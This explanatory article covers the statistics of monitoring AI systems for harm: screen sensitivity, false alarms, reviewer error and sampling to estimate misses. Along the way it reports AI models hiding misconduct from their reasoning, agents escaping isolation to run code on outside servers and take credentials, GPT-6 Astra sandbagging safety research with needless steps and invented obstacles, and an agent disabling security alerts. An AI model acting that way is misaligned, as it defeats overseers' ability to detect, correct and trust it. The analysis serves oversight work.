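Monitoring a model during training carries a risk that monitoring customers' conversations doesn't. If a model earns less reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to continue the misconduct but leave it out of its reasoning, which OpenAI says it has observed. Harmful outputs would then look harmless because the text would no longer contain the evidence. When a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training. The monitors run separately, so training doesn't wait for them to finish.

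### How false alarms limit the response

High-priority security alerts usually reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes, but only when paging, the system that calls someone on duty, is switched on. According to Diario TI, false alarms prevent OpenAI from keeping paging on around the clock for all traffic. Only alerts from training the most advanced models can page someone at night. Other alerts go out during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex use.

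The running example shows why this happens even after careful review. The reviewer confirms 272 outputs as harmful, but 200 of them are harmless. If the million outputs were one month's traffic, the staff on duty would get nearly seven false alarms a day. People woken that often for nothing will probably start to ignore the calls, so the operator has to raise the threshold for waking anyone or accept a slower response.

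A slow response can cancel the benefit of early detection. If an alert arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the delay is 63 hours. OpenAI can already pause some work automatically after a critical alert, and it is developing a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismissed such an alert within 30 minutes. The response would then depend less on people being awake, but any false alarm not dismissed in time would stop legitimate work.

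### A replay and a live detection

OpenAI tested its current monitors by replaying recorded agent behaviour from a real incident. In July 2026, agents in one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained login credentials. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face.

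OpenAI ran this test itself, and nobody has published an independent validation of it. OpenAI also expanded the system because of this incident, so passing the replay is weak evidence that the monitors would catch a different kind of escape, although failing it would have been alarming. The replay also covers only one incident, and a system that misses half of all incidents would pass such a test half the time.

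The replay also doesn't show how people would have responded to the alert. The agents escaped during an evaluation, and according to Diario TI, only alerts from training can reach someone at any hour. If the alert had come on a Friday night, staff might not have seen it in time, even with 30 hours of warning.

A live case in September is better evidence, because nobody had chosen it in advance. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, to get online from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation. The case shows that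 the whole process, from monitoring to human response, can work in practice. It doesn't give a detection rate, which would require knowing how many similar escapes went unnoticed.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but it hasn't published the rates. It reports only that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two other models, Terra and Luna. The company acknowledges that part of this advantage came from optimising the monitoring instructions for Sol.

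### What can a thousand alerts show?

More numbers are available for an earlier OpenAI system, the monitor for internal coding agents that the company described in March 2026. It used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read finished sessions, without a cheap screen, and covered nearly all the traffic. In its first five months it reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, records of everything an agent did during a task. According to Entrelíneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI*, about 1,000 conversations led to moderate alerts that needed human review, and none reached the highest level of severity. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* also puts the volume in the tens of millions. OpenAI said that it couldn't measure how much the monitor missed.

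These counts do show that the monitor raised few false alarms at the moderate level. If it reviewed 30 million trajectories, its false-positive rate would be about 1 in 30,000 even if all 1,000 alerts were mistaken. That is 600 times lower than the rate for the screen in the running example. Staff had about seven alerts a day to handle. This supports having a strong model review everything when the operator can afford it.

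The counts give no information about sensitivity. Suppose all 1,000 alerts OpenAI received were correct. If the monitor catches 80% of misconduct, there were 1,250 cases and it missed 250. If it catches 5%, there were 20,000 cases and it missed 19,000.

The absence of top-level alerts is also hard to interpret. When an event has not occurred in a large number of trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3 divided by that number. For 30 million trajectories, that puts the rate of top-level alerts below 1 in 10 million. To get from alerts to incidents, the operator has to divide by the monitor's sensitivity:

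highest plausible number of incidents ≈ 3 / sensitivity

If the monitor catches every serious incident, there were at most about 3 among the 30 million trajectories. If it catches half, there were at most 6, and if it catches 5%, at most 60. These figures assume that every serious incident is equally likely to be detected. If the monitor can't detect a particular kind of incident at all, any number of them could have occurred without an alert.

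Comparing alert counts over time is also risky. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that such measurements depend on what work the models are given and which failures the monitors can detect. If employees give a new model harder tasks, it may set off more alerts than the old model even if it is no less trustworthy. Fewer alerts could mean that a model behaves better or that it hides its behavior better. OpenAI adds that rare failures may appear only after long observation, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, the company can't learn what the model would have done next.

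### Misconduct that looked like poor work

In a report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI describes one clear case of behaviour that its monitors missed. Its researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing badly on some safety research tasks. The model added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misconduct.

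These sessions are harmful but look harmless. Coding agents often abandon good solutions or misjudge what is blocking them, so a reviewer who reads one poor session has little reason to suspect anything worse than incompetence. To investigate, OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the tasks presented as safety research and about 16% on the others.

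The comparison revealed a pattern that reading the sessions one at a time had not. But a difference in averages can't identify which sessions were affected, since Astra also failed most of the criteria on the other tasks. The comparison showed the researchers where to look, but a monitor that judges each session separately would still have trouble identifying the affected sessions.

The cause is uncertain. Marcus Williams, commenting on the result, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model judged the tasks questionable and did them poorly instead of openly refusing. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation. Whatever the cause, the research is equally bad for an operator who relies on it.

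### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

Since June 2026, Anthropic has used a different kind of cheap screen, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude, the company's model, to assess the conversation's safety. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also includes a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

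This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and the system keeps the intermediate results in memory, so the model only has to process the instruction and generate a few more words. It takes more compute than a probe, which generates no text, but it also reports the kind of harm and a priority, which an operator can use to decide which cases to review first.

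Anthropic says that on its Claude Fable 5 model, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. For high-priority conversations, the figure is 94%. If the same rates held in the running example, the method would flag 78 of the 100 harmful outputs and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 1 flag in 129 would be correct. The method would have almost the same sensitivity as the example's screen but raise half as many false alarms.

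But the stronger classifier is the reference standard, meaning the procedure whose results are treated as the truth, and it also makes mistakes. Suppose all its flags are correct but it finds only 70% of harmful conversations. Self-assessment would then catch 78% of those, or about 55% of all harmful conversations. It might also catch any share of the 30% that the classifier missed, from none to all, so its true sensitivity could be between about 55% and 85%.

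The false-positive rate, by contrast, may be too high, because the comparison counts it as a false alarm when self-assessment correctly flags a harmful conversation that the classifier passed. Anthropic says the method has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had not identified, so some of the apparent false alarms in such a comparison may be correct flags. The company also says it has used the results to improve its other classifiers.

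A model that assesses itself may also repeat its own mistakes. If careful wording persuades Claude that a request is innocent, Claude may still think so when it assesses the conversation. Karne found this pattern with probes, which tended to miss the same softly worded requests that the model wrongly answered. Self-assessment has one advantage over the screens in that study, because it takes place after the reply, which may make the purpose of a vague request obvious. Zhang, Xia and colleagues expect the assessments to improve as the models do, but a more capable model will also give more useful help to the people it fails to recognise as dangerous.

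### Screens for a single kind of harm

Since July 2025, OpenAI's safety reports on its models, called system cards, have described a two-tier monitor for biology. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether the content is dangerous. The classifier only has to recognise the subject and does not distinguish harmless users from malicious ones.

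With this division of work, the first tier catches look-alikes that are openly about biology. It also flags almost every legitimate biologist, so separating harmful conversations from harmless ones falls almost entirely to the second tier. If 2% of the outputs in the running example were about biology, the reasoning model would have about 20,000 to read, roughly as many as the example's screen flags. Someone could still get past the first tier by disguising the subject, as attackers did with Anthropic's early classifiers by giving chemicals innocent names.

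Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reported in October 2026 that a monitor had a sensitivity of 93% and a false-positive rate of 5.5%. Both are the company's own figures. The likelihood ratio is only about 17, though the figures compare well with many of the experimental results. At the running example's base rate of 1 in 10,000, the monitor would flag 93 harmful outputs and about 55,000 harmless ones in a million outputs. Its precision would be about 0.17%, or 1 correct flag in 592.

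The monitor would find 13 more harmful outputs than the example's screen but would require about 35,000 more reviews, or roughly 2,700 for each additional harmful output found. It would be far more useful where harm is more common. If 1 in 100 outputs were harmful, about 15% of its flags would be correct.

OpenAI has reported a different kind of gain for its classifier of child sexual abuse images, which it says flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abuse images. A similar improvement in the running example would shrink the review queue from 20,078 outputs to about 10,400 and keep all 80 harmful ones that were in it. Precision would nearly double, from 1 in 251 to 1 in 131. For this kind of harm, fewer false alarms also mean fewer innocent people suspected of a serious crime. However, the classifier would still miss 20 harmful outputs. A company can report this improvement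 without knowing how many abuse images its classifier misses, because reviewers can count the images flagged and the abuse found among them.

### Harm that never reaches the screen

All these rates apply only to outputs that the screen examines. An operator who wants to know how much harm the system finds also has to consider coverage, the share of outputs that reach the screen at all:

overall sensitivity = share of harmful outputs that reach the screen × share of those that the system finds

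In the running example, the screen and the reviewer together find 72 of the 100 harmful outputs, assuming every output is screened. Real coverage can be lower. METR, an AI safety research group that tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model qualified for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. At that coverage, the example's system would find between 54 and 68 of the harmful outputs.

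That calculation assumes that harmful outputs are as common in the unmonitored traffic as elsewhere, but they could be much more common there. If the unmonitored quarter contained half of the harmful outputs, the system would find only 36. The July incident is an extreme example, because it began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI had no misconduct monitors running. A better probe or a lower threshold would have made no difference, so the replay mostly shows the value of turning monitors on.

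OpenAI has since extended its coverage. It says it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with all internal Codex traffic. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that monitoring covered most internal and external settings where its most advanced models are deployed, including all internal deployments that use tools. Because "most" refers to the number of settings, the share of traffic left unmonitored could be small or large.

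Coverage can also lapse after an operator has set it up. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had disabled security alerts because a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it thought the instruction included the alerts. An operator who then sees no alerts could easily conclude that nothing is wrong. Routine test cases that should trigger an alert would help reveal the problem.

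The system has more gaps outside the company because of privacy and technical limits. OpenAI runs a version of it when customers use tools with models that exceed the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. This version can pause a conversation and warn a business customer, but it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's reviewers. It covers requests with tools made through the Responses API, but not those made through the Chat Completions API. Some customers also have agreements that OpenAI will keep none of their data. The monitor may then have less context, so it can miss harm it would detect inside the company.

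## What does full review add, and how far can it be trusted?

Full review can settle cases that a screen can't, because the reviewer has more evidence. A screen usually scores one output or the activations behind it. A reviewer can read the whole exchange, look up the relevant instructions and permissions, see what the AI's actions did, and take time to check facts. But reviewers also make mistakes, and these are harder to notice than the screen's because operators usually treat the reviewers' verdicts as the truth.

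The agent that copied a customer database shows how much this evidence can change the odds of harm. In the running example, a copy that the screen flags has a 1 in 251 chance of being harmful. The reviewer searches the company's records for an engineer's approval. Suppose 95% of routine copies have an approval on record, and so do 2% of unauthorised copies, because someone forged it or the agent reused an old one. Finding an approval multiplies the odds of harm by 0.02 / 0.95, which lowers them from 1 to 250 to about 1 to 12,000. Finding none multiplies them by 0.98 / 0.05, or about 20, which raises the chance of harm to about 7%.

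The command is identical in both cases. Even without an approval, the copy is probably routine, so the reviewer should ask the engineer before calling it a breach. The reviewer also has to check what the approval covers, since permission to copy the data to the company's backup server doesn't extend to a server elsewhere.

Sometimes the harm is visible only in the result. Snowflake describes an agent that terminated a process for every user of a cloud workspace. Stopping a process is an ordinary command, and a screen that reads only the command can't detect how many people it will affect.

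### An audit of 610 flagged sessions

In October 2026, Snowflake published an audit of a detector that monitors its staff's use of AI agents. Reviewers examined the original requests, the agents' actions, evidence of authorisation and the outcomes in 610 sessions that the detector had flagged.

| Verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
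| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

The detector's precision was therefore at least 3.4%, and at most 8.0% if every candidate and unresolved case turned out to be harmful. Most flagged sessions were legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as defensive security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence could replace context. Raising the detector's threshold would probably have done little to improve precision, because reviewers needed to know who had asked for the work and whether that person was allowed to.

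Like OpenAI's alert counts, the audit can't show how much the detector missed, because it included no unflagged sessions. Snowflake also doesn't give the total number of sessions, so nobody can calculate the false-positive rate or tell whether 3.4% reflects a good detector or a high base rate.

Snowflake is reporting on its own product. It is building the detector into a service called Cortex AI Gateway, and it reviewed the sessions itself. It does say the figures don't measure accuracy in production, because the detector selected the cases, the reviewers applied a conservative standard and 26 cases remain open.

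In a separate description of its system, Snowflake reports two trials of a cheap model followed by a reasoning model with more context. The first covered about 6,000 sessions by staff who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. The system initially found risky activity by every staff member, but issued no alerts once it considered what they had permission to test. Context can evidently clear false alarms even in a group where everyone is flagged. However, the system would have produced the same result if it had excused anyone with permission to test, and Snowflake doesn't mention trying it on someone who exceeded their permission.

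The second trial covered about 12,000 sessions by ordinary engineers. The system flagged three people, and further analysis confirmed one case, the agent that terminated the process. The other two people were developing software whose behaviour looked like network mapping.

### Why people miss rare targets

The running example assumes a reviewer who recognises 90% of harmful outputs. If the reviewer is a person, that share may fall as harmful outputs become rarer. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images in a simulated airport baggage screening task. Participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

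In a phone game studied in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), players missed even rarer targets more often. They found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Training doesn't remove the problem. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that newly trained screeners missed rare targets too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of the cases. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later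 read the same 100 mammograms in a single session and missed 12%. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those 7 were visible.

The review queue in the running example is 0.4% harmful, close to the 0.3% of screening mammograms that normally show cancer. If reviewers caught harmful outputs at the rate the radiologists caught cancers in the clinic, they would find 56 of the 80 in the queue. A trial on a test set in which half the outputs were harmful would have led the operator to expect 70.

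The two readings in the hospital study differed not only in how rare cancer was but also in setting, since one was real clinical work and the other was an experiment. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20%, compared with 27%), though the difference could be chance. Fewer false alarms would be consistent with radiologists demanding stronger evidence before reporting a cancer. But under the usual statistical model, which treats the evidence in healthy and cancerous images as two bell curves of equal width, a change of that size would have raised misses only to about 17%. The rest of the increase in misses may be chance, since there were only 50 cancers, or may come from working conditions in the clinic.

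Other studies have found weaker effects of prevalence or none. Evans and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not affect radiologists' area under the ROC curve. Some misses are slips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who keep answering "nothing here" can get into the habit of answering too fast. Letting people correct their last answer removed the effect in one simple task, but not in searches of realistic luggage X-rays.

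*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest synthesis so far, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and supports the idea of a stricter threshold. When targets were rare, people could tell them from other items about as well as when they were more common, but needed much more evidence before reporting one. There was no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The size of the effect is less certain, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked usable data, and few studies tested targets rarer than 1%.

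The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. In some experiments, including one on road hazards, it appeared only with such feedback. When people classify items one at a time without feedback, the threshold can move the other way, and they start to include milder examples as clear ones become rare. Deciding whether an AI's reply is harmful is more like classifying an item than finding a knife in a bag, and reviewers rarely learn whether they were right. They could become too strict or too lenient, and an operator can't tell which without testing them.

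All these experiments used images, so they are only indirect evidence about people who read conversations and agents' logs. A language model that judges each session separately has an advantage over a human reviewer because it isn't affected by how many harmless sessions came before, but it has other weaknesses.

### How often do reviewers disagree?

In the Gemini experiments described earlier, three language models judged short prompts, and the most capable, Gemini 2.5 Pro, missed the most attacks. The models saw only the prompts, so the experiments don't show how well a model would do if it could also check permission records and results. But they are a reason not to assume that a stronger model will be a reliable reviewer.

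Human judgment isn't a fixed standard either. In the study by McKenzie and colleagues, human annotators disagreed about which conversations were high-stakes. The six radiologists in the hospital experiment disagreed about whether they could see cancer in 8 of the 15 cases that the clinic had missed, even though biopsies had confirmed all 15.

When harm is rare, two reviewers can agree on nearly every case and still disagree about most of the outputs that either of them flags. Suppose two reviewers read the example's queue. Each recognises 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. They would agree on 98% of the queue, but both would flag only 67 (14%) of the about 477 outputs flagged by at least one of them.

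Disagreements between reviewers help find mistakes. In its trials, Snowflake had three reasoning models reread every session, including those its system had cleared, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed. In the two-reviewer example, a person would read about 410 disputed outputs, including 14 harmful ones that one reviewer had missed. But a harmful session that every model clears never reaches a person, and models may make the same mistakes. Snowflake doesn't report how often its models disagreed or how often each was right.

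### When the reviewer's verdict counts as the truth

To measure how well a screen works, an operator has to compare its flags with a reference standard, usually the reviewer's judgments. The reviewer's mistakes then distort the screen's measured performance. Suppose the operator has a reviewer read all 1,000,000 outputs in the running example. The screen's true sensitivity is 80%, but the operator may calculate a quite different figure.

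| Reviewer's mistakes | Outputs called harmful | Of these, flagged by the screen | Apparent sensitivity of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Misses 10% of harmful outputs at random | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| Misses all 20 look-alikes | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| Misses 10% at random and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs | 10,089 | 272 | 2.7% |

If the reviewer misses harmful outputs at random, harm looks rarer than it is, but the screen's apparent sensitivity doesn't change. A blind spot that the reviewer shares with the screen is more dangerous, because the harmful outputs they both miss are never counted as harmful. The screen then seems to catch everything, and more review by the same reviewer would only reinforce that impression. If the operator trains a new screen on the reviewer's verdicts, it will probably have the same blind spot.

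The reviewer's false alarms distort the figure in the other direction. In the last row, the reviewer calls 9,999 harmless outputs harmful, and the operator wrongly counts nearly all of them as harmful outputs that the screen missed. A reviewer who is wrong about only 1% of harmless outputs is therefore useless as a reference standard here unless someone checks the outputs that the reviewer calls harmful.

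Finding a reviewer's blind spot requires evidence from another source. In medicine, a cancer found later can provide it. In *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 1,225 women whose cancer was detected at a later screening. They judged that the earlier reading had missed 22% of the cancers and that another 32% had shown minimal signs. Hindsight affects such judgements. Evans and colleagues report that estimates of missed cancers range from 10% to 35%, depending on whether the person rereading the mammogram knows about the later cancer.

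A victim's complaint or a breach discovered months later could play the same role for AI outputs. But if a poisoning passes for natural illness, or an agent quietly does research badly, people may never trace the harm back to the session that the reviewer cleared.

### Queues, delay and fatigue

At two minutes each, the 20,078 flagged outputs in the running example take 669 hours to review. If they arrive over a month, that is full-time work for between four and five people. The operator needs some spare capacity beyond this, because flags don't arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer, random arrivals and variable review times, the average wait is:

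wait = average review time × share of time busy / (1 − share of time busy)

With two-minute reviews, a flagged output waits 8 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 38 minutes at 95% and more than three hours at 99%. If flags arrive faster than the reviewer can clear them, the backlog keeps growing. A team sharing one queue has shorter waits, but its waits also rise steeply as it nears full capacity. Lowering the screen's threshold to catch more harmful outputs can therefore delay the response to all the harmful outputs it catches.

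The order of review matters too. In *When AI Is Not Enough*, Cai and Zychlinski model a hospital where an AI system sorts scans into suspected positives and suspected negatives, and radiologists read both. Reading the suspected positives first helps most sick patients, but those the AI wrongly sorted as negative wait longer. Their rule for ordering the work depends on how much harm waiting does, how long each kind of case takes and how often the AI is wrong.

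They also allow for anchoring, the tendency of a first opinion to influence a second, by assuming that radiologists take longer to correct a wrong AI verdict than to confirm a right one. If this effect is strong enough, the hospital may do better without the AI's sorting. They reached these conclusions through mathematics and simulation and did not test the rule in a hospital. An operator who worries about anchoring can at least hide the screen's score until the reviewer has given a verdict.

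Long runs of harmless cases also wear down attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A shorter queue may therefore help reviewers stay attentive as well as save them time. Snowflake processes about 18,000 agent sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. One reviewer could spend ten minutes on each flagged session in a working day, whereas the queue in the example would bring in about 670 cases a day.

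### Privacy

The records that make a review accurate are often private. To decide whether a question about a toxin came from a student, a reviewer might want to see the person's other conversations, name and employer. But nearly everyone whose records the reviewer opens will have done nothing wrong.

Removing personal details helps, but only if the record keeps the relevant facts. Snowflake replaces access keys and users' identities with aliases before a model reads a session. If a final scan still finds sensitive data, the system rejects the whole session instead of passing on part of it. Authorised staff can still see the real identities. A redacted record can still show that the user is a security engineer with permission to test a certain server, which matters more for the review than the engineer's name. However, the aliases change with every session, which makes it harder to notice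 a plan spread over several.

When the customer and the AI company are different organisations, each may hold only part of the evidence. Snowflake describes Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI developed with Snowflake's help. OpenAI's software reviews activity automatically, but OpenAI doesn't keep the content and no outside person reads it. The customer investigates any alerts and chooses what to share. This works well for an employee's mistake, because the customer has the permission records, but badly if the customer itself is misusing the model.

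### Second readers, planted cases and an "undetermined" verdict

A second human reader can catch some of what the first one misses. If the first reader finds only 56 of the 80 harmful outputs in the queue, as the hospital results would suggest, an equally good second reader whose mistakes were independent of the first's would find about 17 of the other 24. That would take another 669 hours, or about 40 hours for each additional find, compared with 12 for the first reader.

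The real gain is likely to be smaller, because some targets are hard for everyone. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people saw the same images twice. For some of the images, they missed the same target both times almost twice as often as chance would predict. Studies of pairs of searchers conflict. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the effect of rarity and another in which it didn't.

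Planting known harmful cases in the queue is cheaper and may keep reviewers alert. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of 250 displays. For 50 of the students, they also mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and gave the answer after each of these. These students found more of the real targets than they did without the extra displays. Another 52 students, who saw their extra displays in a single block where half contained a T, improved about as much. Neither group raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study of several remedies in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases worked no better than having two people screen.

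The planted cases also have to resemble the real ones. In another experiment, people searched for both T and O, and their improvement on each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Reviewers who keep seeing planted requests for weapons may therefore get no better at noticing unauthorised database copies. Airports already add images of fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags, but CREST's *What improves people’s ability to detect rare targets* warns that these may not look real enough to change how often screeners expect a threat.

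In the running example, the operator would need to plant about 2,140 harmful outputs to raise the harmful share of the queue from 0.4% to 10%. Reviewing them would take about 71 hours, roughly a ninth of the time a second reader needs, but someone would first have to write that many convincing cases.

Far fewer planted cases are enough to measure how good the reviewers are. Evans and colleagues suggest using their method as a routine audit, since the radiologists didn't recognise the planted mammograms. With 50 planted cases and 15 misses, an operator could be 95% confident that the reviewers' sensitivity to such cases was between about 56% and 81%. The estimate would not apply to any kind of harm the operator hadn't thought to plant.

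Reviewers need a way to record that the available evidence can't settle a case. Snowflake lets them ask for more context and requires a written reason for every verdict. In its audit, reviewers confirmed 21 sessions and asked for more context on 26. If they had been made to choose between harmful and authorised, the number of confirmed cases could have more than doubled without any new evidence. Snowflake also records crashes, lost inputs and empty answers from its models as failures, so that sessions it failed to review don't count as harmless.

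An "undetermined" verdict is useful only if it leads to follow-up. For the database copy, the reviewer can ask the engineer and keep the agent from using the new server until the engineer answers. The operator should set a deadline for that answer. Otherwise, reviewers can easily put off difficult cases, and undetermined cases will pile up unread.

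## How can anyone find out what the screen missed?

Suppose reviewers read every flagged output and nothing else. In the running example, perfect reviewers would find 80 harmful outputs, all of which the screen had flagged, so its measured sensitivity would be 100%. A screen that caught only one of the 100 harmful outputs would get the same score, because the reviewers never see the outputs that the screen passed.

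Statisticians call it verification bias when reviewers check mostly flagged cases against the reference standard. It is common in medicine because doctors rarely order a biopsy after a negative scan. To measure sensitivity, the operator has to have reviewers read some unflagged outputs too, then adjust the estimate for the small share they read.

### Weighting the outputs that reviewers read

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Each reviewed output stands for the similar outputs that nobody reviewed, so it counts for more than one:

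weight of a reviewed output = 1 / its chance of review

Suppose the operator reviews all 20,078 flagged outputs and a random 5% of the 979,922 unflagged ones, the same share that OpenAI sends to its reviewing model. Each reviewed output is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being reviewed, so a flagged output has a weight of 1 and an unflagged one has a weight of 20. On average, the 5% sample contains one of the 20 harmful outputs that the screen missed.

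| | Outputs reviewed | Harmful outputs found | Weight | Estimated harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,078 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 48,996 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The estimated sensitivity is 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%, which is correct. Without the weights, the operator would calculate 80 / 81, or 98.8%. The false-positive rate would also be wrong, at 29% instead of 2%, because false alarms make up a much larger share of the reviewed outputs than of all traffic.

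The correction works only if the operator knows each output's chance of review, and if that chance depends on whether the output is harmful only through things the operator has recorded, such as the screen's result. Choosing outputs for review because users complained about them breaks this condition. Suppose the only unflagged outputs reviewers read were 1,000 that users had complained about, and 5 were harmful. If the operator treated these 1,000 as a random sample, each would get a weight of 980, giving an estimate of 4,900 missed harms and a sensitivity of 1.6%. The operator should instead put the outputs with complaints in their own group, where each has a weight of 1, and draw a random sample from the rest.

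### How little a random sample shows

The corrected estimate is right on average, but it can be far off for any one sample. The table gives the chance of each result from a 5% sample when the screen has missed 20 harmful outputs and the reviewer makes no mistakes.

| Harmful outputs in the sample | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 20 | 80% |
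| 2 | 19% | 40 | 67% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 60 or more | 57% or less |

Reviewing 49,000 unflagged outputs would take the operator about 1,630 hours at two minutes each, well over twice as long as reviewing all the flagged outputs. More than a third of the time, the operator would find no harmful ones and estimate that the screen misses none.

The bound used earlier for OpenAI's alerts, 3 divided by the number of trials, is called the rule of three. It estimates how large the harmful share could be when a random sample contains no harmful outputs. It works because the chance of finding no harmful outputs in a random sample of n, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% when the harmful share p is about 3 / n. For the 5% sample, the bound is 3 / 48,996, or about 1 in 16,300, which allows for about 60 missed harms among the 979,922 unflagged outputs. With 80 caught and 60 missed, sensitivity would be only 57%.

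*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same rule to about 100,000 conversations. A behaviour needs a rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size. In the running example, 0.002% of unflagged outputs are harmful, so a sample of 100,000 unflagged outputs would contain two harmful ones on average, and would contain none about 12% of the time.

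A much larger sample helps. Reviewing half of the unflagged outputs would usually put the estimated sensitivity between about 73% and 88%, but it would take more than 16,000 hours. The operator could also combine smaller samples over time. If the million outputs are a month's traffic, reviewing a 5% sample every month would find about 12 of the year's 240 misses, enough to place sensitivity between roughly 70% and 89%. But that figure is an average for the year, so it might not reveal that the screen got worse in the autumn because users had learned to evade it.

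A small random sample is more useful as a warning that the screen is missing many harmful outputs. If the screen caught 80 harmful outputs and missed 400, a 5% sample would contain about 20 of the misses and would almost always contain at least one.

The weights also multiply the reviewer's mistakes. With the 1% false-positive rate assumed earlier, a reviewer would wrongly mark 490 outputs in the 5% sample as harmful. Unless someone rechecked those outputs, they would add 9,800 misses that never happened to the estimate.

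### Choosing the sample by score

The operator can use the scores of unflagged outputs to look where misses are most likely. The simplest way is to divide the outputs into groups, called strata, and sample some more heavily than others. Suppose 18 of the 20 missed outputs are among the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs. The operator could use half of the 48,996 reviews on those 50,000 and half on the other 929,922. Each harmful output found in the first group would then count as about 2 misses in the estimate, and each one found in the second as about 38.

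Reviewers would find about nine of the misses instead of one. The estimate's standard error, its typical distance from the truth, would fall from 19.5 misses to 9.6. A plain random sample would need about 174,000 reviews to do as well.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to each output separately. The operator picks outputs with high scores more often and gives them correspondingly less weight:

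estimated share of harmful outputs = (1 / n) × sum of z × p / q

Here n is the number of outputs reviewed, and z is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The chance of picking the output in a plain random draw is p, and the chance actually used is q. An output given ten times its usual chance of being picked counts a tenth as much. If the operator gives an output a tenth of its usual chance and it turns out to be harmful, it counts as ten ordinary finds. In a 5% sample, where an ordinary find represents 20 misses, that one output would represent 200, which can make the estimate badly wrong.

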